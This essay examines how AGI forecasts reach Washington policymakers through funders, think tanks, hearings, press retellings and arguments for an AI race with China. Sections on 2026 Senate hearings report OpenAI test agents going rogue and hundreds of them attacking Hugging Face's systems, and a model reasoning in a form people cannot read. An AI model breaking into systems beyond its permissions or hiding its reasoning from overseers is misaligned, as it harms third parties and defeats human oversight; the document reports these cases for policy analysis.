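CSET received more than four-fifths of this money. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) got several smaller grants, including one in 2020 that supported the work of Paul Scharre, who later advocated licensing advanced AI. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, found that several well-funded AI policy groups had appeared in the city within months, most with links to effective altruism.

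A think tank can turn a blog post into something an official can cite, as RAND did with its April 2026 review of AGI forecasting. It may also help write policy. According to Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* (December 2023), RAND "played a crucial role in drafting" President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Of all the 2023 reporting on these routes, this comes closest to showing influence on a decision. But it does not show that AGI forecasts persuaded the White House to issue the order, and RAND's chief executive had recently worked there.

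The think tanks deny that donors decide their conclusions. RAND said it had strict rules against this, CSET said it chose its own research and recommendations, and CNAS said it took no institutional positions.

### Whether repetition made a contested view seem settled

Critics told Politico that this network distorted the debate. In the December article, an AI and biosecurity researcher who asked for anonymity to protect their funding described "having that messaging constantly in your face" and warned that much of Washington had come to assume AI posed an existential risk without first asking whether it did. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the network drew attention away from biased and inaccurate systems already in use. She also expected licensing to protect the largest companies from competition.

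The funders had links to those companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy official, sat on its board. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows had a conflict of interest when they worked on laws that affected their funder's interests. Four days after the first article, Fortune (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", although Politico had found some of the fellows' placements on Horizon's own website.

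Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies or select people for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said that the funder had no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows. However, a document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though they did not need to hold any particular worldview.

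Levine called the idea that financial interests motivated the group "misguided" and argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies most. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, acknowledged "genuine and important expert disagreement" about existential risk and said he did not want to hide it. He said that data on catastrophes that have not happened will always be limited, and that people had also called the group's work on pandemics speculative before COVID.

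Repetition can mislead officials even when every speaker is sincere. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AGI will arrive by 2030, then hears from a policy fellow, a think tank and a hearing witness that it will. Suppose each of them is twice as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false. If the three reached their views independently, the official's estimate should rise to 67 percent. If all three relied on the same chart, the official has heard one piece of evidence three times, and the estimate should rise only to 33 percent.

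Legislators' comments to Politico that autumn do not fit the critics' strongest claim, that Washington had come to treat the danger as settled. Schumer said that experts at a Senate forum disagreed about the risk and that he would look at it seriously because the stakes were so high. Representative Ted Lieu, who was influential on AI in the House, was not sure the threats were real. He also noticed that few of the people lobbying him asked for rules on biased facial recognition. His remark supports a weaker version of the charge, that the network influenced which problems legislators heard about more than what they believed. Supporters and critics both attributed the network's success partly to Congress's shortage of technical staff.

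### Company briefings and private dinners

OpenAI dealt with Congress largely in private in September 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to testify at the hearing where Kokotajlo appeared. A spokesperson told reporters that the company had received the invitation only the Friday before and had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). On 29 September, the day before the hearing, President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson met AI executives behind closed doors. The executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding".

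Nobody outside those meetings knows what the companies said about how soon their systems might automate research, or whether anyone asked. The company leaders who have the best evidence also stand to gain or lose a great deal from what officials decide.

Forecasters and their funders never had officials' attention to themselves, because investors and executives built their own network. Jacob Helberg, a technology industry adviser, held a dinner for legislators and Silicon Valley insiders on Washington's Embassy Row. The Daily Herald's *The tech billionaires who helped ban TikTok want to write AI rules* reports that the supper club that grew out of it later took money from investor Peter Thiel's venture firm and became a powerful lobbying force. Its members wanted technology to serve American nationalism and competition with China.

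### A meeting on AGI in the Capitol

The Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the Manhattan Project founded in 1945, held a meeting about AGI in the Capitol on 18 September 2025. About 80 people attended, including Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu and specialists from RAND and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, partnered on the event and paid for it.

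According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), speakers defined AGI in several ways. One described it as an almost unlimited supply of programmers, another as a machine for deceiving governments and armies, and a third as a system that speeds up AI research. Estimates of when it would arrive varied as widely. The summary cites Altman's prediction that it would arrive within the decade and sceptics' estimates of ten to twenty years. Some participants warned against basing policy on any single date, because past forecasts had been unreliable. Others pointed out that expert forecasts had kept getting shorter.

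Participants broadly agreed that not knowing when AGI would arrive was a reason to prepare early. They favoured "no-regrets" measures, worth taking whether AGI came soon or late, such as more government capacity to test models and a way for companies to report incidents. Officials can accept this advice without choosing between forecasters, which makes it easier to adopt but also makes it harder to tell what part any forecast played in the decision.

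The organisers held the meeting under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The published summary therefore shows that Foster and Lieu could have heard these arguments, but not what either thought of them.

Ten months later, six House members from both parties proposed that developers submit their most powerful models to independent security audits, an idea close to the testing discussed at the meeting. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that proposal alongside an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities halt AI models. Both proposals came just after OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had gone rogue during testing. That incident is a simpler explanation for the timing than the meeting, though the meeting may have made some legislators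 readier to act.

### Scenarios, public statements and the defence press

A published scenario can reach officials without a meeting. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the team wanted to reach a wide audience, and that he thought a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, spent much less time on the project than the others, but Lifland thought his rewriting probably contributed a great deal to its success. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* attracted many readers in 2024, a few months before a congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project to build AGI.

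When a blog reader asked the AI Futures Project whom it tries to reach, it replied that its top priority is being correct and its second is explaining its ideas clearly and engagingly to a wide audience. "Targeting specific powerful groups is maybe third priority", it added, although the team does talk to people in government and to partisans on both sides. Another reader thought that anyone who expected AGI so soon should set up a lobbying organisation. Kokotajlo answered that his skill was forecasting and that others would probably be better at advocacy.

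This strategy depends on officials or their advisers coming across the work. Trade publications help. Croxton's Defense One article on Sentinel's new date, for example, reached people who work on defence, few of whom are likely to follow a forecasting group. But an article shows only that a forecast was available to them, not that anyone in the Pentagon planned differently because of it.

A forecast about AI, though not a timeline, moved from public statements into an official letter within days. On 10 September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to Altman to open an investigation of OpenAI because its agents had broken into another company's systems. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Hawley cited three Anthropic researchers who had said that week that AI had a greater than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade. *Hawley probes OpenAI over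 Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported that the senator used the warnings "to bolster his inquiry".

### Kokotajlo's testimony of 30 September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack gave a forecaster, METR president Chris Painter, the chance to address senators. He told them that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) described the incident as the hearing's central example.

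Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September, with Ajeya Cotra among the planned speakers. The announcement, covered in Stan (2026), *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, presented her as an investigator of the Hugging Face attack. Cotra is also the forecaster who wrote the Biological Anchors report.

Two weeks later, Kokotajlo testified to the disaster management subcommittee, which Hawley chairs, at a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". He told the senators that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards superintelligence and planned to get there by automating AI research. He said it was unclear when they would succeed, but his team thought it could happen "any year now". He added, "I personally would guess about 50% chance by end of 2028." He published the text of his five-minute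 talk in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026).

Kokotajlo was careful to give a probability, call it a guess and separate his own number from his team's view. His milestone was automating the whole process of AI research, and he gave no date for AGI or superintelligence. Less than six weeks later, the AI Futures Project's November revision put roughly the same milestone in 2027, so the hearing record contains an older estimate.

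Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, similarly said that the leading companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) supported his view that abilities were outrunning safety by citing the progress of Anthropic's Claude at speeding up the code that trains a small model. Claude made the code 3 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. Both men work in the AI safety community, so the senators had not heard two independent forecasts.

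Kokotajlo asked for far more openness from AI companies, and complained that METR had investigated only one of several rogue incidents and had just six days on OpenAI's premises. He also wanted the government to move computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of their computing power for research and development, and suggested cutting that share to, for example, 10 percent.

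### What the senators did with it

Hawley's main interest was liability. "If you break it, you pay for it", he said. LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hawley was unsure whether AI would cause human extinction but was deeply concerned about cyberattacks by AI agents. He and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed civil and criminal penalties for developers and operators whose agents hack other people's systems. Graham (2026) covered the bill for federal technology staff the next day in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.

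Liu wrote that Kokotajlo's description of AI systems building their successors led to a debate about China. Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, worried that slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, argued that China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government that tightly controls the internet would let rogue agents operate unchecked in its economy. He then asked Hobbhahn how far away AI was from communicating in a form that people could not read. Hobbhahn answered "minus 12 months" because researchers had already seen such reasoning in an OpenAI model.

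Other senators used the hearing to support proposals that did not depend on when AGI might arrive. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked about incident reporting, which was close to Kokotajlo's first request. Blumenthal promoted a Hawley bill that would require the Department of Energy to test advanced AI. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, argued that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough. Kokotajlo's proposal to limit computing power seems to have drawn much less interest.

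The testimony cannot have prompted most of these proposals, because they came first. Hawley had announced his liability bill the day before. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported on 15 September that Hawley and Blumenthal were already pressing for a vote on their AI bill. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a ban on superintelligence by 4 September, before Sanders's private briefing as well, according to Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*. The text of the ban came out on 23 September. The bill would also create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

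Forecasters may still have influenced the people who wrote these bills through earlier conversations, fellows or *AI 2027* itself. The hearing can't show whether they did, because senators often call witnesses who will support a bill they have already drafted. Later legislation would be a better test. Many people want audits and incident reports, so a law requiring them would be weak evidence of whose advice Congress had taken. A limit of around 10 percent on the share of computing power that companies may use for AI research would be much stronger evidence of Kokotajlo's influence.

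## How dates, definitions and doubts change in the retelling

When Kokotajlo testified in September 2026, the senators heard his probability, his milestone and his doubts from him. Officials hear most forecasts second- or third-hand, from a newspaper, a report or a colleague's memo, and everyone who passes a forecast on has to shorten it. They usually keep the year but often drop the probability, the exact milestone, the forecaster's name and the conditions.

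### Four kinds of distortion

Some retellings replace a range of probabilities with a date. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, quoted the range correctly and then shortened it to "they predict superintelligence in 2027". At the low end of that range, this AI would probably not arrive before 2028. Tadepalli had already written an explainer of the evidence and was arguing against the forecast, so neither ignorance nor a wish to alarm readers explains the slip.

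The same phrase also replaces one milestone with another. In January the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* had used Top-Expert-Dominating AI as its working definition of AGI and reserved "superintelligence" for vastly superhuman systems. Mowshowitz used "superintelligence" even for the Superhuman AI Researcher, which only has to do research. One forecast can therefore reach an official as a date for AGI or for superintelligence, depending on who passes it on. Mowshowitz lists six events that people mean by "timelines", from the development of a system with some ability to the death of every human.

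Policy documents can make bigger jumps between milestones. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report urging the United States to build superintelligence in a secure project, warned that "the window to act is closing fast". Its next sentence was about how soon AI might automate most software engineering, a much lower bar than superintelligence. Readers have to assume that one would lead to the other, which sceptics dispute. In 2024, a congressional commission blurred milestones within a single definition, describing AGI both as matching humans and as surpassing the sharpest of them.

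Forecasters also blur definitions when they present their own work. The AI Futures Project published a graph of Kokotajlo's AGI medians since 2018. The late 2020 figure was his date for a "point of no return", the late 2023 figure was for when AI could automate 99 percent of fully remote jobs, and the April 2025 figure was for an intelligence explosion. The figures for 2018 and early 2020 are guesses based on the probability he gave for 2040. The team listed the wording behind each entry, but someone who sees only the graph would think all the figures were forecasts of the same event.

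Forecasts can also be repeated without saying who made them. *America's Superintelligence Project* reported that "many in Silicon Valley" believed AI able to automate most software engineering was less than a year away. It gave no names or probability for this claim, so readers cannot later check who was right or find out how many people held the view. The claim still spread, and the website of Prince William County, Virginia, has a copy of the report. An estimate can also be attributed to the wrong person, as happened to Kokotajlo in January 2026.

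Conditions are the easiest part of a claim to drop because they make a sentence clumsy. The text of the AI Futures Project's November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but its title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", omits that condition, and many people see only a title. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, kept the conditions in the subtitle, "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Repeating only the last four words turns a warning about a trend into a prediction.

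### Why the doubt goes first

James March and Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, described the general process in their book *Organizations* (1958). They used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when people draw a conclusion from evidence and pass on only the conclusion. The next person cannot judge how strong the evidence was and can only decide how far to trust the sender. March and Simon saw that this gives power to whoever writes the summary.

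Small doubts add up quickly when each retelling drops them. Suppose an analyst is 80 percent sure that a trend in AI will continue. A think-tank writer takes the trend as given and is 80 percent sure that it leads to automated research by 2028. An adviser takes that as given and is 80 percent sure that automated research would upset the military balance. The adviser tells a minister "80 percent". Everyone has been honest, but if the conclusion needs all three steps, the chance that they all hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent.

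Specialists retelling METR's report on Anthropic dropped some of its doubt in the same way. Anthropic's staff had used emoji reactions in informal polls to report how much the latest model sped up their own work, and by October 2026 the reported speed-up had reached 12 times. According to Tadepalli, METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but Tadepalli's explainer and Cotra's both used the figure to show that AI's help could account for the whole acceleration. Tadepalli then calculated that even a speed-up of seven times would imply that Anthropic would rather fire 98 percent of its researchers than give up its best models. OpenAI's answers to a similar question are a reason to keep METR's doubt about the figure of 12. Its researchers' answers implied a speed-up of about 1.3 times, though the comparison is not quite fair, because OpenAI asked about giving up its newest models for an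 older one, not about working without AI.

METR's main estimate also became simpler as it travelled. Lifland and colleagues repeated METR's range, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, in their first paragraph but used a single number, 1.7, in their model. One way to get 1.7 is from METR's central figures, a doubling of the pace with about 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI, since two to the power of 0.8 is about 1.74. The same formula gives about 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and about 2.4 at the top. One version of the team's calculation assumed the speed-up was already 1.2 in May, so the bottom of the range would imply no acceleration since then. With 1.7, their model put the median for a Superhuman AI Researcher in February 2027, a date that depends heavily on an estimate METR was unsure of.

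The people who doubt a claim least are often those who use it but did not produce it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found this pattern when he studied nuclear missile guidance for *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). The engineers who built and tested the systems knew how much could go wrong. Outsiders who disliked the programme, or who backed a rival weapon, also doubted the accuracy figures. The most confident people were committed to the programme and used the figures but had not produced them. MacKenzie called this the certainty trough, because a graph of doubt against distance from the science dips in the middle.

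Many AGI forecasts reach policymakers through staff at think tanks, laboratories and defence departments, who read them in order to write about something else, such as budgets or weapons. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Cook and Pruet, 2025) was written for readers like these at Los Alamos, one of America's nuclear weapons laboratories. It argues that AI threatens the assumptions behind the current defence programme, and its introduction begins with predictions from leading AI companies.

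MacKenzie's pattern does not fit AI perfectly, because company leaders are as close to the technology as anyone and often sound very sure. They are also committed to the technology and have a commercial interest in it. But insiders sometimes state their doubts. In October 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI had an "internal goal" of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and added, "We may totally fail at this goal." Someone who sees only the date, without that caveat, may mistake the goal for a forecast.

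Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, found that people can interpret the same words of probability differently even when the words are passed on unchanged. In 1951 his office judged that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent put the odds at about 65-35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20-80 to 80-20.

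In a 1964 essay, Kent proposed fixing the meaning of words such as "probable", which would mean about 75 percent, give or take 12. Some of his colleagues, whom he called the poets, disliked tying language to numbers, and he admitted that he had not won them over. The American intelligence agencies later adopted a similar scale, and a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog suggested that the team use one too.

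### A three-year delay from an unchanged forecast

Forecasters who give numbers face another problem, because a single forecast contains several dates. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster gives these chances of AGI arriving.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 16% | 24% |
| 2028 | 12% | 36% |
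| 2029 | 9% | 45% |
| 2030 | 7% | 52% |
| 2031–2035 | 4% each year | 72% |
| Later, or never | 28% | |

The forecaster's most likely year for AGI is 2027 (the mode), but the cumulative probability first passes 50 percent in 2030 (the median). A reporter who asks in January for the most likely year writes "AGI in 2027". Another, who asks in June when AGI will probably have arrived, writes "AGI in 2030". Readers who compare the two articles see a three-year delay, although the forecaster has not changed the forecast. If the reporters had asked in the opposite order, AGI would have seemed to move three years closer. Neither article includes the forecaster's 24 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2027.

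The error also inflates real changes. If the forecaster did change her mind and shifted every number in the table to one year later, the new median would be 2031. Comparing it with the old mode of 2027 would make a one-year change look like a four-year one.

### The reported delay of *AI 2027*

On the opening page of *AI 2027*, the best-known AGI scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues called it "our best guess" about what the arrival of superhuman AI might look like. Scott Alexander, one of the five writers, was much more cautious the same month in his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He asked whether the team really thought things would move so fast and answered, "Sort of no". Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, and other members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. They kept the story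 in 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and, Alexander added, because it would be annoying to change.

Alexander suggested treating the scenario as "80th percentile fast", meaning about 20 percent of the possibilities were as fast or faster. This is compatible with calling 2027 the most likely year. In the invented forecast above, no year is more likely than 2027, yet 76 percent of the probability falls after it. But a reader needed both pages to see this, and the page with the title became the famous one.

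Around the end of 2025 the team published a new forecasting model, and several newspapers reported a delay. The Guardian's story also ran in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. It reported that the team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and that the new horizon for superintelligence was 2034. In the team's original scenario, superintelligence had arrived by early 2028, so the forecast seemed to have slipped by six years. The article mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines, but it compared the dates without accounting for either point.

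The AI Futures Project replied by listing three errors and naming the publications that had made each. The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that the team was once confident about 2027. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old mode (the single most likely year) with the new model's output. The same four had attributed the forecast on the model's website to Kokotajlo, but its default settings were Eli Lifland's.

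The last error made a big difference because Lifland expected AGI about four years later than Kokotajlo did. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's median for automated coding at the time as late 2029. The headlines were about Kokotajlo, but the date in the early 2030s was not his. It was not quite Lifland's either, since he expected automated coding about a year and a half later than the model's output and Top-Expert-Dominating AI a year and a half earlier.

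The website's figure was the date the model gave when each input was set to its median value. That date is neither the mode nor the median of the model's possible dates, and it can differ a lot from the median. If AGI needed two stages, each equally likely to take one, two or nine years, the median for each stage would be two years, so the median inputs would give a total of four. But only four of the nine equally likely combinations add up to four years or less, and the median total is ten years.

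The milestone had also changed. The 2025 forecasts were about a "superhuman coder", but the new model predicted an "Automated Coder", which the team considered somewhat weaker. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The newspapers' phrase "code autonomously" covered both milestones.

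The newspapers were right that the dates had moved later. Here are the two men's median dates for AGI.

| | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years later |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3½ years later |

Kokotajlo wrote on X that the team's timelines were already "longer than 2027 when we published" and had since become a little longer. The Guardian and The Independent both quoted the post, so their readers could see that 2027 had not been the team's original estimate. The Independent also kept his remark that there was a lot of uncertainty.

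Later versions departed further from the original. The Guardian's story said that *AI 2027* "envisions" a superintelligence that destroys humanity, and mentioned lower down that this was one possible ending. On 7 January, TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) said the scenario had "predicted" that outcome. The Guardian's headline announced a delay to humanity's possible destruction, although the article noted that the new forecast gave no date for that.

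The team accepted part of the blame. It called the comparison of mode and median "wrong, but tricky", because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It also admitted that people other than the journalists had struggled to follow how its views had changed. The website had described its default settings as Lifland's, but the team switched them to Kokotajlo's to reduce the confusion. The scenario's opening page did not carry a note about modes and medians until November 2025, more than seven months after publication, and by then the title had started to damage the team's credibility.

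Getting newspapers to correct their articles was harder. A member of the team wrote in the comments on a copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that they had contacted every publication. Only one replied, and it denied that its article contained any errors.

The reported delay soon went out of date too. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. In August their dates moved slightly earlier again, and in November the whole team said a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027. An official who had read only the January headlines would have thought the danger was receding when the forecasters were about to reverse most of the delay.

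### Superintelligence "as soon as next year"

On 19 November 2026 Defense One ran Croxton's article under a headline that ended "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". The headline may not have been an exaggeration. The table compares it with forecasts published in the previous two weeks, including one in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* by Patel (2026), the host of a popular podcast on AI.

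| Forecaster | What would arrive | When | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 6 November | Superintelligence | Within a year, on a naive extrapolation | Acceleration compounds |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Patel, 13 November | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly as early as 2027 | Automated research compresses years of progress into one |
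| Mowshowitz, 18 November | AI that can automate AI research, or even all digital work | "Substantial chance" in 2027 | No collective decision to slow down |

The headline is fairly accurate by comparison. "As soon as" marks the early end of a range, and "may" expresses doubt. The headline's year, 2027, was the early end of Patel's range but closer to the middle of the AI Futures Project's, so the headline if anything understated that project's forecast. Sentinel, whose new date Croxton also reported, expected superhuman AI in about 2028, a year after the one in the headline.

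"May arrive as soon as next year" has the weakness that bothered Kent, because it would be true whether the chance were 3 percent or 60 percent. For a Pentagon planner, a 3 percent chance might justify a study, while a 60 percent chance would call for changes to this year's budget. Headlines have room for one number but seldom for a spread of probabilities.

"Superintelligent" also describes a more capable AI than most of the forecasts do. Lifland and colleagues, like Patel, were writing about AI that equals or beats the best human experts, not AI that far surpasses them. The second may soon follow the first, as forecasters who expect automated research to speed up progress believe, but others reject that argument. Three days after the headline, Tadepalli objected that METR had measured only how much AI was speeding up AI research. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence usually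 accept that AI can automate much of that research. They doubt the next step, because an AI that is superb at machine learning may still lack data from other fields, which takes time to gather. If they are right, METR's report should change an official's estimate of when AI research will be automated much more than the estimate of when superintelligence will arrive.

The phrase "experts say" hides how much the experts had in common. Most of their new evidence came from METR's report on one investigation at one company. Lifland and colleagues named the report as their biggest reason for changing their timelines, Cotra's post discussed it, and Patel's essay used it as evidence. Patel also thanked Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for working through much of the essay with him.

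## How forecasts become arguments for a race with China

People who expect AGI soon disagree about how governments should respond, but many American politicians have settled on one answer: the United States must get there before China. This answer depends on three claims, which people often make all at once:

- AGI is near.
- Its first owner will gain decisive power over everyone else.
- A rival is racing to build it.

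Any of these claims could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence. METR's time horizons, for example, are evidence that AGI is near, but not of what Chinese leaders want.

| Claim | What counts as evidence | What a crash programme does if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is near | Measured trends and forecasts | Starts years too early |
| The first owner gains decisive power | Earlier technological leads, war games | Buys an advantage that other countries can live with |
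| A rival is racing | The rival's plans, spending and chips | Gives up time for safety work to beat nobody |

### Securitisation

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that speech moves a subject out of ordinary politics, where people debate it and weigh it against other things, and into security, where leaders claim the right to break the usual rules. Someone with authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something the audience values, such as the state, and demands exceptional measures. The book calls this a securitising move, which becomes securitisation only if the audience accepts it. The move works best when the speaker describes a threat to survival, a point of no return and a way out.

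They set aside whether such threats are real. Even if an asteroid were heading for Earth, someone would have to persuade governments to suspend their budget rules. They generally preferred ordinary politics because an emergency cuts off debate.

A short AGI timeline gives the argument for a race its deadline. If China might gain a decisive weapon in 2050, Congress has time to hold hearings, fund research and change its mind. If the date is 2028, Congress has perhaps two budgets left, and an objection that would normally deserve a study looks like a dangerous delay. But a short timeline is just as good an argument for a treaty or a pause, and Bernie Sanders used similar fears to propose banning superintelligence. The timeline becomes an argument for a race when combined with claims that AGI would bring decisive power and that a rival is racing to build it.

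### Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"

Aschenbrenner published his 165-page essay series in June 2024, after OpenAI fired him. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and launched the essays alongside a fund to invest in AGI. He therefore stood to gain if investors believed him, though he was also betting on his own forecast.

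Leopold Aschenbrenner made his case for a race in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. His main example of decisive power was the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner expected billions of automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each year would then bring at least ten years of progress, so a lead of two or three years would be as large as the coalition's. He thought such a lead could even defeat nuclear deterrence, because better sensors would find submarines and swarms of tiny drones would disable missiles.

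The arithmetic works if a hundredfold larger scientific workforce can get weapons built as fast as it can design them. The coalition had spent its 20 or 30 years manufacturing tanks and aircraft and training people to use them. Aschenbrenner replied that robots would build the factories too, though he granted that unknown frictions could slow everything down. His claim about decisive power is therefore also a forecast about robotics and manufacturing, which METR's tests of software tasks don't measure.

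In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner was much more careful about China than his chapter title, "The Free World Must Prevail", suggests. He thought Chinese models were at best as good as those of second-tier American labs. But he wrote that "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", the Chinese Communist Party could compete by building more and by stealing American algorithms. China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in the previous decade as the United States had in total. He wrote, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP", but proposed planning on the assumption that a full Chinese effort would come.

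In Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's terms, the chapter is a nearly complete securitising move. Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" and that American labs had to secure their secrets within 12 to 24 months. His way out was a "healthy lead" of about two years, which he wanted partly for safety. A country that far ahead could pause to check whether it could control its AI, which would be too risky with a lead of only two months. He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", at least until the United States was clearly winning and could offer China a deal.

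### The commission's top recommendation

Five months later, on 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) published its *2024 Report to Congress*. Congress created this advisory body in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. The first of the report's 32 recommendations was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commissioners proposed multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that makes American suppliers fill defence orders before others. All twelve commissioners approved the report.

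The recommendation gave no date for AGI, so someone who doubts that AGI is near would find no forecast in it to dispute, although a wartime programme makes little sense unless AGI is fairly close. It also gave no budget, and Tong reported for Reuters in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission had offered no specific investment strategies.

Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who hosted the Embassy Row dinner for legislators and technology insiders, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". He was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the government. Reuters gave no evidence for or against his claim.

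In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in Obsolete the same day, the journalist Garrison Lovely looked for the evidence in the full 793-page report. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the recommendation to race for it. As evidence of Chinese ambitions, American officials most often cite a 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the size of China's AI industry, which Lovely put at about $190 billion. A market forecaster expected the American AI industry alone to be worth more than that by then. Lovely thought the target fitted ordinary industrial growth better than a plan to build AGI. This is suggestive at most, because Chinese officials wrote the plan before large language models existed and could have changed their aims since.

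Lovely complained that the commission would have published evidence of a Chinese race if it had any, though he did not deny that China was racing. The commissioners had received classified briefings, so they may have known things they could not publish, but they did not rely on secret evidence in their own account of the proposal.

He also objected that the commissioners had defined AGI both as matching people and as surpassing the smartest people. The difference matters because a government signing contracts to "acquire" AGI would need to know when a contractor had delivered it. Lovely found other signs of weak expertise, including references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and a sentence that called the company OpenAI a model.

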